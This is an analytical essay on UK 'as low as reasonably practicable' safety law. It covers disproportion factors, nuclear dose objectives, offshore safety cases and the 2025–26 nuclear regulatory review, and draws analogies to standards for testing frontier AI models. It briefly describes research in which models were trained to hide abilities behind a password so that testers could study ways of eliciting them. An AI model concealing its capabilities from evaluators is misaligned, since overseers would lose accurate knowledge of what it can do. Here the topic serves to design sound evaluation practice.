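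Errors in the frequency can matter much more. HSE notes that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the most pessimistic value, HSE is not persuaded by a result that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than that margin. In the example, a precaution costing £150,000 has a ratio of about 16, which is more than 10 but less than three times 10. With inputs uncertain by a factor of three, the precaution would have to cost more than about £278,000 for the calculation to be convincing evidence that the company could omit it.

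For most decisions, HSE relies on whether the duty holder has followed good practice and does not expect a detailed calculation of this kind. A duty holder cannot rely on a calculation alone to argue that a risk is ALARP, and cannot use one to excuse a risk in the unacceptable band, evidently poor engineering, or a failure to meet another statutory duty.

### Radiation doses at nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors can avoid some of this arithmetic because they can express the framework's limits as radiation doses. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which took over HSE's nuclear work, uses two figures for each kind of exposure. It expects a new plant to meet at least the Basic Safety Level. Once a plant is below the lower figure, the Basic Safety Objective, inspectors do not normally press for further reductions, though the operator must still make them if they are reasonably practicable.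 For people outside the site during normal operation, the Basic Safety Level was originally a radiation dose of 1 millisievert a year, which is also the legal limit, and the objective was 0.02 millisieverts. ONR revised its risk levels in 2026.

The objective of 0.02 millisieverts is the framework's lower boundary, a risk of 1 in a million a year, expressed as a dose. According to HSE, a yearly dose of 1 millisievert carries an average risk of death of about 1 in 20,000 a year, mostly from cancers that develop decades later. If risk is proportional to dose, one fiftieth of that dose, or 0.02 millisieverts, carries a risk of 1 in a million. The risk at the 1 millisievert level is half the limit of 1 in 10,000 that HSE considers tolerable for the public.

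Since nobody can measure such small doses in each neighbour, operators estimate them for imaginary people with unusually high exposure. HSE's examples are a child who never leaves the house nearest the site, someone who eats as much of the most contaminated local food as is plausible, and someone who stays at the worst spot throughout an accident. Hardly anyone lives like this, so the real risk to most neighbours is lower than the estimate.

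An operator that meets a dose objective can be fairly sure that the inspector will not usually ask it to do more. The objective works because scientists have an accepted way to convert a dose into a risk of death. AI testers have no accepted way to convert a model's score on a set of hacking problems into the number of people the model might harm.

### Safety cases offshore

Oil and gas platforms have no single measurable quantity comparable to radiation dose. Their crews face fires, explosions, structural failure and helicopter crashes, and the operator has to estimate each risk and argue that its precautions are sufficient. In 1988 explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the installation is safe enough.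 Under the current 2015 regulations, an installation cannot operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

A safety case has to show that the operator's controls reduce the risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE expects that operators can often do this by showing that they follow good practice, but it sometimes wants them to compare the cost of further options with the risk those options would remove. HSE's *ALARP SPC 9* (2025), a circular for inspectors who assess safety cases, still requires the disproportion to be gross and leaves "gross" undefined. The HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* says that inspectors compare the operator's net cost with the benefit and consider both in relation to the risk before the improvement.

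How an operator counts lost production can decide an offshore case, because a platform may earn far more in a week than a new valve costs. If the oil stays in the field and the operator can extract it later, HSE lets the operator count only the interest lost through the delay and some running costs, not the full value of the oil it could not pump during the work. If lost production is a major factor in the operator's decision, the operator must also show that doing the work during a planned shutdown would not change the result.

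AI developers could face the same question. A month of extra testing would defer revenue and cost the developer little more than interest if customers bought the model a month later. But the revenue would be lost if a competitor took those customers for good.

### When nobody knows the probability

The formula needs a frequency for the accident. Engineers can often estimate one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and alarms. Decision theorists use the term "deep uncertainty" for cases where nobody can justify choosing one probability from a wide range. If analysts could say only that the chemical plant would explode between once in 10,000 years and once in 10 million, the spending limit at a factor of 10 would be between about £930,000 and £930. The company could then justify almost any decision by choosing the frequency that suited it.

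HSE handles uncertainty by using cautious assumptions and testing how far the result depends on them. When the likelihood is very uncertain, it assumes that the accident will happen and concentrates on the consequences. This is a sensible way to decide which hazards need controls, but it does not make the formula work. Treating the explosion at the chemical plant as certain would raise the spending limit to about £370 million at a factor of 10, and almost any precaution would fall within it.

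A small, frequent accident and a rare catastrophe also have the same expected value if the average number of deaths is the same. One death every 50 years and 1,000 deaths every 50,000 years both average 0.02 deaths a year, yet many people would pay more to avoid the catastrophe. HSE can allow for this with a higher factor and with its separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more. But it based the value of preventing a fatality on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. This is very little evidence of what a society would pay to avoid losing a whole town, and multiplying the value by 10 doesn't add any.

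A single disproportion factor cannot easily serve as both a deliberate bias towards safety and a margin for error. If the estimated frequency might be a hundred times too low, a factor of 10 does not cover the error, so it leaves no bias towards safety. HSE avoids part of this problem by asking for cautious inputs as well as a factor. However, caution at both stages may lead an operator to spend heavily on a risk that was never large.

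HSE says that cost-benefit analysis informs its decisions on regulation but does not determine them, and that political considerations and fairness may also count. This is the best defence of the calculation, and a good answer to the objection that HSE mistakes a rough estimate for a fact. It does not help a duty holder who wants to use the formula to decide when to stop, because under deep uncertainty the decision depends mostly on the judgement that HSE adds to the calculation.

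Nuclear regulators have had to make such judgements. In 1988 HSE calculated that the chance of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor was about 1 in a million a year, but it could not quantify human error and some other causes. It therefore put the true chance between that figure and 1 in 100,000. By 1992, according to HSE, better analysis could include many of these causes, and the estimate for a large release was well below 1 in 100,000.

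Reactor software posed a harder problem, because testers could not try every combination of inputs. HSE considered that nobody could justify claiming that such software would fail less than about once in 10,000 demands. For modern British plants, it insisted on a simpler, hardwired backup that could shut down the reactor if the software failed because of a fault that testing had missed.

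## When is following good practice enough?

An inspector usually decides whether a risk is ALARP by comparing the duty holder's precautions with "relevant good practice", the established controls that the regulator already accepts for that kind of hazard, without doing a calculation. Following these controls is usually enough when the hazard is familiar. When it is new, unusually dangerous or outside the scope of those controls, the duty holder has to follow whatever good practice exists and then consider what else is reasonably practicable. Good practice in capability elicitation is much less settled, but developers and regulators could probably agree on a minimum.

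### Why inspectors seldom need a calculation

HSE tells its new staff that they can decide "the great majority of cases" by referring to good practice. Most of the discussion with the duty holder is then about whether a standard is relevant and whether the duty holder has applied it properly. For example, a factory owner with a circular saw fits the guard that the standard describes and does not have to estimate how many injuries it would prevent over ten years.

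HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003), guidance for inspectors, defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has "judged and recognised" as satisfying the law. The people who set such a standard have normally already weighed the risk against the sacrifice. HSE explained in a circular it has since withdrawn that a duty holder who follows good practice therefore doesn't need to consider cost and risk explicitly, but is still bound by the legal duty. The duty holder must still show that the standard is relevant and up to date.

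A company cannot use a low estimate of its own risk to avoid good practice. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, another withdrawn circular, this one for major chemical sites, quotes the principle from HSE's 2001 framework that controls must meet authoritative good practice as a minimum "irrespective of situation based risk estimates".

### Where good practice comes from

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for nuclear inspectors, ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice come first, followed by the regulators' published guidance. Below these are other written sources, such as guidance from government departments, British and international standards, and documents from industry and professional bodies. Well-established but unwritten industry practice comes last.

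Approved codes come first because the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* gives them a special status. Under section 16, HSE can approve its own code or someone else's after consulting other bodies and obtaining the Secretary of State's consent. Under section 17, departing from a code is not in itself an offence. But if the prosecution proves that the defendant did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat the matter in question as proved unless it is satisfied that the defendant complied with the law in some other way.

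Read literally, section 17 adds little to a charge under section 2 or 3. It applies to matters that the prosecution has to prove, but section 40 already requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The code would still be useful evidence of what the employer could have done. HSE also assures employers that following a code is enough to comply with the law on the specific matters it covers, although section 17 does not provide for this.

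ONR describes other good practice as a regulatory policy concept with "no legal basis", although a court is likely to find the regulator's view persuasive. A duty holder can choose a different method, but HSE will want assurance that the risk is no greater than it would be under good practice.

### Good practice, common practice and best practice

HSE can recognise an unwritten industry custom as good practice, but not merely because most companies follow it. The custom must be well defined and take account of the risks, the cost of the controls and what they achieve. It should also deal with hazards at source as far as possible, and rely as little as possible on procedures or protective equipment. Handing out ear defenders might fail this last condition if quieter machines were available. The courts may be more lenient, since Lord Mance in *Baker* was reluctant to require action that responsible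 employers of the time had thought unnecessary.

HSE does not require best practice, a term it usually uses for controls above the legal minimum. If a few employers adopt stricter controls, HSE tells inspectors not to enforce those controls on others until it has evaluated them and recognised them as good practice. An employer that exceeds the legal standard may later return to it.

The offshore industry is stricter about removing precautions. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the trade association Oil & Gas UK, discusses the argument that an operator need not repair a safety device because, for example, the platform will soon close. It calls this argument "reverse ALARP" and rejects it because the company once installed the device, so repairing it must be good practice. This does not follow if the device was always more than the law required, since HSE would let the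 company return to the legal standard. The rule works better as a presumption that the company can rebut.

A developer would face the same dispute if it had fine-tuned its earlier models as part of testing and wanted to skip that step for the next one. It would need a better reason than cost, such as evidence that fine-tuning had never been necessary or that the new model did not present the same hazard.

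### When good practice is not enough

Following good practice may not be enough where an accident could harm many people at once and the standard does not fully cover the circumstances. The duty holder must then look for further measures and take those that are reasonably practicable. Where the possible consequences are severe, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that a failure is unlikely.

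HSE calls this deciding from "first principles", because the duty holder has to compare risk and sacrifice directly. The comparison often takes only common sense or professional judgement. ONR reduces it to two questions: what more could the duty holder do to reduce the risk, and why should they not do it? Only the harder cases need a cost-benefit analysis.

Complex installations need this wider assessment even if each part meets its own standard. HSE's design guidance, *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, explains that joining separate systems may increase the risk. Similarly, a developer might test a model thoroughly on its own and then connect it to a company's email and payment systems, where it could do things the tests did not cover.

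Good practice also changes as knowledge and technology improve, which has caused disputes in the nuclear industry. New plants must start from current good practice, but older plants need to meet it only so far as is reasonably practicable, and a partial upgrade may be enough.

### How the offshore industry separates familiar from novel hazards

Oil & Gas UK distinguishes three "decision contexts", which are points on a continuum:

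| Context | Typical decision | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| A | Familiar activity with well-understood risks | Good practice |
| B | Unusual activity, some uncertainty, unclear or competing good practice | Good practice and engineering risk assessment |
| C | Unproven technology, great uncertainty, disagreement among experts | Good practice where it exists, detailed risk assessment and a precautionary approach |

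In one example of context B, an operator planned a pipeline from a new well to a platform 8 km away and had to decide whether to install a subsea isolation valve, which can cut off the flow if the pipe leaks near the platform. Good practice did not provide an answer, because some similar North Sea pipelines had valves and others did not. Without the valve, the pipeline would add about 4 in 100,000 to an individual's yearly risk of death, which was already 3 in 10,000. The total was still within the tolerable band, so the operator had to install the valve unless it was not reasonably practicable.

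The analysts found that flames from a leak could reach the crew's refuge and the nearby lifeboats. They then considered how often such pipes had failed and how quickly the crew could close the valves at the wellhead. A cost-benefit analysis showed that installing the subsea valve was reasonably practicable, even though other operators had managed without one.

In context C, the company replaces uncertain estimates with cautious assumptions. It may have to take a precaution whose cost appears grossly disproportionate, because it cannot show with enough certainty that the risk is ALARP without that precaution. It should consider the realistic worst case, but not hypothetical hazards for which there is no evidence.

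Objections from pressure groups or the national media can also move a decision towards context C. A company may be wise to take more care over a controversial decision, but publicity does not make an installation more dangerous, and Asquith weighed only risk and sacrifice in *Edwards*. The later edition, OEUK's *Guidance on Risk-Related Decision Making, Issue 3.1*, still has three tiers.

By these criteria, testing a new and highly capable AI model for dangerous abilities would mostly belong in context C. But some steps, such as letting the model run code or attempt a problem several times, require no new science, and a standard could cover them even if it could not cover all of the testing.

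### What could count as good practice for elicitation?

HSE can recognise guidance from other government departments as good practice. The UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of government, has published a protocol for elicitation experiments. HSE can also recognise guidance agreed by an industry body, which for AI might be the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. METR is an independent evaluator, so its methods would more likely become good practice if the industry or a regulator adopted them. HSE would still have to judge whether following any of this guidance satisfied a duty under the 1974 Act, if the Act applied to releasing a model at all.

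AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* starts from the need to test models at the upper limit of their abilities. That is a sensible aim, but a developer would also need to know which steps to take and how much work to put into each. As an illustration, a minimum standard could cover seven parts of the work:

| Part of the work | Possible minimum | What the tester would still have to judge |
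|---|---|---|
| "Helpful-only" version | Test a version without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests | Whether it still holds back in less obvious ways |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model briefly on similar tasks | How many examples to use, and whether they teach new skills |
| Tools | Provide at least the tools that users will have | Which specialised tools to build |
| Repeated attempts | Allow several attempts and report the success rate | How many attempts are enough |
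| Computation | Allow at least as much as an ordinary user could buy | How much a well-funded attacker might spend |
| Expert time | Have a specialist examine failures and improve the method | How many days to spend |
| Reporting | Record every method, including those that failed | How much to publish without helping attackers |

The entries in the middle column should be fairly easy to agree on. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and a test without tools is weak evidence of what a product with tools can do. Most of the disagreement would be about amounts, such as how many attempts to allow.

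In another example from Oil & Gas UK, an offshore operator had to decide how often to maintain its pressure safety valves, which release gas or liquid before the pressure bursts the equipment. An industry code gave intervals of one to six years, too broad a range to settle the interval for a particular valve, and failure rates varied by a factor of almost 100 between uses. The operator therefore used a risk assessment to set a maximum interval for each valve, and was more cautious where a valve had a poor record or none. An elicitation standard could likewise set a range and leave the tester to choose within it, but testers have no comparable failure records for a new model.

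Agreement on how to plan and report tests may come sooner than agreement on how much testing to do. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for AI evaluations based on pre-registration, in which testers write down their plan before they see the results. The contributors come from the European Commission's AI Office, the Alan Turing Institute and several universities. If a developer recorded in advance when it would stop testing, it could not easily stop at the first reassuring result.

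### What twelve developers have promised

At an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, developers committed to publishing frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the twelve that companies had published. They used 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria were divided into four equally weighted groups covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. One of two researchers first scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

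The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. A company that adopted the strongest of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would score 54 per cent.

No company comes close to 54 per cent, because the companies are strong on different criteria. Suppose there were only two equally weighted criteria, and one company scored 80 and 10 while another scored 10 and 60. Their averages would be 45 and 35, but a company that matched the better score on each would average 70.

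Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company makes a commitment, this is evidence that it is practical for others. The argument is reasonable, but it does not make the commitment good practice in HSE's sense. The 18 per cent is closer to common practice and the 54 per cent to best practice, and neither shows what a regulator would require. The criteria were deliberately ambitious, so a company could fall well short of 100 per cent and still meet a reasonable minimum.

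The study measures written commitments, which are easier to make than to carry out. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a "model card", a document describing a model and its test results, although it had committed to sharing model cards. They also acknowledge that a company may do more in private than it promises, and that they assessed whether commitments existed, not how good the processes were. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored.

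The overall score also covers audits, information security and board oversight, so it is a poor measure of how well a company elicits capabilities. The details are more useful. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which would be too vague for HSE because it requires good practice to be clearly specified. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could allow standards to weaken across the industry. HSE guards against this by distinguishing common practice from good practice, so a custom does not satisfy the law just because every competitor has adopted it.

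### Can such a young field have a minimum standard?

There is good evidence that elicitation practice is unsettled. *The Elicitation Game* reports many cases in which people drew out abilities that a model already had, sometimes long after its release. The researchers trained models to hide abilities behind a password, then tested which techniques could reveal them. They would have had less reason to run this experiment if they already knew which techniques were reliable. None of the twelve companies committed to a process for discovering entirely new kinds of risk, and all of them scored between 0 and 10 per cent on that criterion.

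But this would not help a developer much under HSE's approach. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* says its detailed ALARP guidance is for work where good practice "is not yet established", or where there is a risk of disaster. A company without a standard to follow has to justify its decisions more fully, because nobody has already weighed the risk against the sacrifice for it.

Developers can also agree on some basic steps before they agree on the best technique. They can disagree about how much fine-tuning to do and still accept that testing only a version of the model trained to refuse is inadequate. The main danger is that they would treat the minimum as all they had to do, or keep following it after better methods appeared. A regulator could reduce that danger by reviewing the standard regularly and, as HSE does for new technology, expecting companies to consider what more they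 could do.

A minimum would be most useful against a developer that tested very little and then cited the small risk it had found as a reason to stop. If the basic steps applied whatever the estimated risk, that excuse would fail. A developer that had completed all of them would still have to decide whether another week of testing was worth the cost.

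## Has the test produced too much safety work in the nuclear industry?

British nuclear operators have probably spent too much on some very small risks, but it is not clear that the gross disproportion test is the cause. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) describes expensive precautions that achieved little, but an operator who applied the test properly could have refused at least some of them. He proposed abolishing the test. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government accepted much of his diagnosis but promised instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in law.

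### Spending on very small risks

Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, announced the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in February 2025. Its job was to find ways to build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply without making them less safe. John Fingleton, an economist who once ran the Office of Fair Trading, led the taskforce and made 47 recommendations. He called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects.

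Fingleton argues that operators and regulators have come to focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable". His main evidence is the Basic Safety Objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year for people outside a nuclear site. The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, 135 times as much, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 millisieverts.

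These comparisons show that the dose is small, but a small dose may still be worth reducing if doing so is cheap. Fingleton has a stronger point about 2006, when the nuclear regulator lowered its dose targets because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR acknowledges that estimates of radiation risk had not changed significantly.

He also describes a change to the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design that Hitachi-GE submitted to British regulators for assessment. During the assessment, the designers added high-efficiency filters to two ventilation systems. Fingleton calls the change expensive and says it cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

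If he means the public limit of 1 millisievert, each neighbour would have avoided at most 0.0001 millisieverts a year. At the risk per millisievert that regulators assume, the filters would have cut each neighbour's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 200 million. If 10,000 neighbours all received the full benefit, it would be worth £100 a year at HSE's 2001 value of £2 million for preventing a cancer death. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the limit on reasonable spending would be £1,000 a year.

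Fingleton does not give the price of the filters, but they almost certainly cost more than that. The calculation leaves out any benefit from trapping radioactivity in an accident, which could be far larger. Some scientists think regulators overestimate the harm from very small doses. If they are right, the routine benefit was even smaller. The gross disproportion test would have let the designers leave out the filters if only routine emissions counted.

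### Good practice that grows stricter

Fingleton's other main complaint is about relevant good practice. ONR writes its guidance for inspectors, but operators often treat it as a list of requirements because following it looks like the easiest way to get approval. Some people in the industry call relevant good practice "regulatory good practice".

He argues that good practice then becomes stricter without any increase in risk. One company builds a plant with an extra safety feature, regulators treat the newest plant as evidence of good practice, and the next company has to match it. HSE's policy of evaluating best practice before enforcing it does not prevent this if operators adopt the stricter standard voluntarily.

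His example is a dispute about how high a crane may lift a load. The Advanced Boiling Water Reactor stores used fuel in a pool on the operating deck, as boiling water reactors normally do. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing the 30-centimetre limit on lifts at Sizewell B as good practice. Hitachi-GE replied that its design already met the ALARP standard and pointed to experience in other countries. Sizewell B is also a different kind of reactor.

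According to Fingleton, the inspector proposed alternatives including dual lifting systems, ramps and a major redesign of the building. One ramp would have needed a structure 230 metres long. He considers these options grossly disproportionate and says that some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the argument had taken significant time and money.

This account gives only one side of the dispute. Fingleton omits references for his case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, and does not say how long the dispute lasted or what it cost. The inspectors may have had good reason to ask about a heavy load falling near used fuel, but a limit taken from a different type of reactor was a poor starting point if they treated it as a requirement.

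Hitachi-GE won the argument under the existing law, so the dispute shows that a designer may have to spend a great deal to prove a precaution unreasonable, even when the designer is right. AI developers could face similar costs if a regulator required all of them to match the most thorough testing that any company had done.

### Operators who do not push back

Much of Fingleton's evidence is about operators being too cautious. One operator told the Taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing partly because it thought the regulator would dislike the idea, but the regulator said that nobody had asked it. Modular manufacturing might have saved substantial time and money.

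Operators have some reason to behave like this. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so companies gain little by cutting costs. Many expect that arguing with the regulator would take more effort than doing the extra safety work. Operators are also poorly prepared to argue, because they often calculate how much a measure would reduce the risk but seldom compare the reduction with the measure's cost.

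An operator that pushes back can succeed. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less elaborate earthquake protection at a new facility, and the regulator agreed without any change in the law. Fingleton credits this with saving about £94 million and nine months.

Excessive safety work can also make a plant less safe. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* argues that workers who spend their time on paperwork may become good at passing audits and lose their sense of what is happening in the plant. The argument is plausible, but it draws on general research into control rooms, which cannot show how often this happens at British nuclear sites.

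It is harder to say how much of Britain's high construction cost comes from excessive caution. Work on Hinkley Point C began 22 years after Sizewell B started up in 1995. The UK government says the country is now paying to retrain an industry and rebuild its supply chain. Costs would have risen for that reason even if every safety decision had been proportionate.

Regulators have accepted much of the criticism. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, told the Chancellor in September 2026 that ONR would avoid unnecessary delay while remaining "unwavering on safety", according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). The Environment Agency supported the Review's aims but said it would need enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms. Fingleton argues that a shortage of experienced staff also leads to overcautious decisions.

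ONR has also published a policy on how its inspectors use relevant good practice. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the policy is meant to make regulation more efficient without lowering safety standards.

### Where the inspector stops and where the operator may stop

Defenders of the dose objectives say that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. Fingleton replies that operators naturally try to meet them because ONR lists them among its "targets", calls them "objectives" and says they reflect modern standards.

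Once a plant meets a Basic Safety Objective, ONR does not consider further scrutiny of its safety case a reasonable use of resources, but meeting the objective does not entitle the operator to stop making safety improvements. The operator may be entitled to stop before reaching the objective if the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate.

Suppose the neighbours of one plant receive 0.05 millisieverts a year, and the only way to reduce the dose is a treatment system costing £20 million. An inspector may keep asking questions because the dose is above 0.02, but the operator can probably refuse to build the system. At a second plant the dose is 0.01, and the operator could halve it by changing a valve setting at no cost. The inspector would normally leave this plant alone, but the operator has to change the setting.

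The same distinction would matter in AI testing. If a regulator announced that it would not ask for more tests once a model had passed a certain set, it would be deciding how to use its own staff. A developer under an SFAIRP duty would still have to ask whether another test was reasonably practicable.

### The proposed test and the presumption

Fingleton wants regulations under section 50 of the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. He argues, correctly, that the case law is inconsistent, but he says that Lord Mance criticised "gross" disproportion in *Baker*, when Lord Mance criticised "substantial" disproportion.

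Under the new test, a duty holder would consider the nature of the hazard, how likely it is, how many people it could harm and how badly, and the cost, time and difficulty of the precaution. Courts already weigh most of this. The duty holder would also consider official policy guidance and whether the precaution might prevent a "desirable activity".

At present the ALARP principle does not explicitly take account of the wider benefits of a power station, and including them could change decisions. Fingleton calculates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing electricity from gas. If a minor precaution delayed the reactor by a year, the extra pollution might do more harm than the precaution would prevent.

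But the people who live beside the reactor would bear a risk so that others could benefit, and most companies could describe their activity as desirable. Fingleton's list also includes no weights, so an operator cannot use it to work out how far a precaution's cost may exceed its benefit before the precaution becomes disproportionate.

Removing the word "gross" would do little about the very small risks in Fingleton's best examples. According to Fingleton, the nuclear industry has in practice used a disproportion factor of 10 at the Basic Safety Level and 1 at the Basic Safety Objective. A factor of 1 already gives safety no extra weight, so the change would matter most near the Basic Safety Level, where people bear the greatest risk and have the strongest claim to protection. For very small risks, his separate recommendation that operators do more cost-benefit analysis would probably achieve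 more.

He also proposes that the government define a "broadly acceptable" risk for the nuclear industry and direct ONR and the Environment Agency to presume that anything at or below that level is ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". This would bring the operator's stopping point much closer to the inspector's.

Fingleton considered going further by creating a "safe harbour", a fixed dose at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP. He decided on balance that the directions would establish the right presumptions without one. A presumption allows exceptions. In the example of the free valve setting, a safe harbour would let the operator refuse to change it, whereas under the presumption ONR could argue that a free improvement was a compelling reason to act. The directions would bind only the regulators and would not change the 1974 Act, so a court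 could still ask what had been reasonably practicable.

### The government's response

The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle in March 2026. It did not adopt all of them as proposed, as Minhinick points out in *Building our nuclear nation*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon. For example, the government said it would define gross disproportion in legislation to help nuclear employers understand the term. It promised to consult by summer 2026 on keeping the same level of protection for workers and the public, and hoped to finalise any changes by the end of the year.

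The effect will depend on the definition. One that set a factor of 10 near the upper limit and 1 near the lower would largely confirm what Fingleton says the industry already does. One that let operators omit a precaution costing slightly more than its benefit would leave the word "gross" with little of its meaning. The drafters will also need to be more careful than the response, which reverses the courts' rule by saying that the *benefit* must not be grossly disproportionate to the cost.

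On small risks, the government agreed that 0.02 millisieverts was too cautious. It did not adopt the proposed directions immediately. Instead, it said it would appoint an independent panel to define the tolerability terms for the nuclear industry by June 2026. It ruled out changing the legal dose limits, the wider tolerability framework, or the assumption that risk is proportional to dose. It said it would take further action if the panel's work did not achieve what Fingleton intended.

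It also promised to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. ONR could then take some of the wider benefits of nuclear power into account in its decisions, without necessarily adding them to the test that operators must meet.

The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill to carry out the Review's recommendations, but gave little detail. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) suggests that the Bill may have to amend the 1974 Act or provide a power to change the test. It also warns that Fingleton's version could affect every high-hazard industry under the Act. The government has spoken only of helping nuclear employers, so it may try to confine its definition to them. A definition for the whole Act would also apply to an AI developer, if the Act covered the release of a model.

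On 30 September 2026, Wangmo reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the promised clarifications, including on risk definitions, were more than 90 days late. On 12 November, operators and regulators still called for urgent reform in a joint reply to the Chancellor, according to nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026).

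### The draft principles of July 2026

On 27 July 2026, without waiting for the panel, ONR published a draft revision of its Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance that contains the Basic Safety Objectives (ONR, 2026). The draft would raise the dose level for people outside a site during normal operation from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year, and the level for employees who do not work directly with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5.

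The draft also replaces the terms that Fingleton criticised. "Numerical targets" become "risk indicators", and Basic Safety Objectives become "Regulatory Focus Levels". ONR says inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets these levels, and that the levels "are not targets for dutyholders".

A dose of 0.1 millisieverts is still a tenth of the legal limit for the public, and Fingleton notes that Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for between 0.1 and 0.3. However, it is five times the old figure, which matched HSE's boundary of 1 in a million for a broadly acceptable risk. The new figure therefore corresponds to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 200,000, which HSE calls tolerable only if ALARP.

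ONR chose the new figure after looking at likely doses around nuclear sites, how accurately they can be measured, and what existing and modern plants achieve. These are reasonable grounds for deciding where to send inspectors, but they do not show that a risk of 1 in 200,000 is broadly acceptable. ONR planned to update its risk framework once it had the panel's findings. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR intended to publish the final principles by the end of 2026.

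If the final version keeps this approach, inspectors will have a firmer instruction to stop asking for further improvements, but operators will still have to make any that are reasonably practicable. An operator at 0.1 millisieverts that ignored a cheap improvement could still be breaking the law, even though the regulator that normally enforces it had told its inspectors not to ask for that improvement.

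## Does the law limit the duty to look for risks, or only the duty to reduce them?

British safety law mostly applies "so far as is reasonably practicable" to the duty to reduce risks, and uses other words for the duty to look for them. Employers must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, and people who design or make work equipment must do "necessary" research. Cost can affect what counts as sufficient or necessary. But in the main cases on sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act, employers argued about whether a risk was real or foreseeable, so the courts did not have to decide whether an investigation would have been grossly disproportionate.

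| Duty | Words about looking for risks | Words about reducing them |
|---|---|---|
| Employers, sections 2 and 3 of the 1974 Act | None | SFAIRP |
| Employers, regulation 3 of the 1999 Regulations | "Suitable and sufficient" assessment | None (other duties apply) |
| Designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers, section 6(1) | Testing "as may be necessary" for a safe design | SFAIRP |
| Designers and manufacturers, section 6(2) | "Necessary research" | SFAIRP |

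### A "suitable and sufficient" assessment

Regulation 3 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 requires every employer to assess the risks to its employees and to anyone else its activities put at risk. The assessment is meant to identify what the employer must do to comply with the rest of safety law. The employer must review it if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, or if the matters it covers have changed significantly. Employers with five or more employees must also record the main findings.

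SFAIRP does not appear in this duty, so an employer that made no assessment could not defend itself by showing that one would have cost too much. The assessment must be thorough enough to be "suitable and sufficient", a phrase the Regulations do not define. HSE's *Management of health and safety at work* (2000), which contains an approved code of practice, says the detail should be proportionate to the risk. It says employers should take "reasonable steps" to identify risks, such as reading manufacturers' instructions and the trade press or asking a competent adviser. They need only include what they could reasonably be expected to know, and do not have to anticipate unforeseeable risks.

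Under the code, a small business with a few simple hazards could rely on informed judgement and published guidance. Another employer might need a specialist to measure air quality. The code expected the most sophisticated assessments from large and hazardous sites, particularly those with complex or novel processes.

If the detail of an assessment need only be proportionate to the risk, an employer who has barely looked for risks could again justify doing little. Under the code, however, an employer could make a rough first assessment to rule out risks that needed no action and to see where a fuller one was necessary. The code also treated scale and novelty as reasons to be thorough, and an employer can see that a process is new before knowing how dangerous it is. By analogy, a developer whose model was more capable than any earlier one would have to begin with a thorough assessment, even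 if no test had yet found anything alarming.

HSE's guide for businesses, *Risk assessment*, gives each duty a different limit. An employer need not take action that would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, and its assessment need only cover what it could reasonably be expected to know. A leaflet of a few pages is weak authority on what a regulation means, but its account fits the regulation's wording.

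The rules on lifting and carrying loads at work have the same structure. They require a "suitable and sufficient" assessment, and then steps to reduce the risk of injury "to the lowest level reasonably practicable", according to a passage quoted in an appeal judgment published by The National Archives. HSE's guidance on these rules, as cited in a Court of Appeal judgment published by The National Archives, gives lifting a teacup as an example of a negligible risk.

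### How courts judge whether an employer looked hard enough

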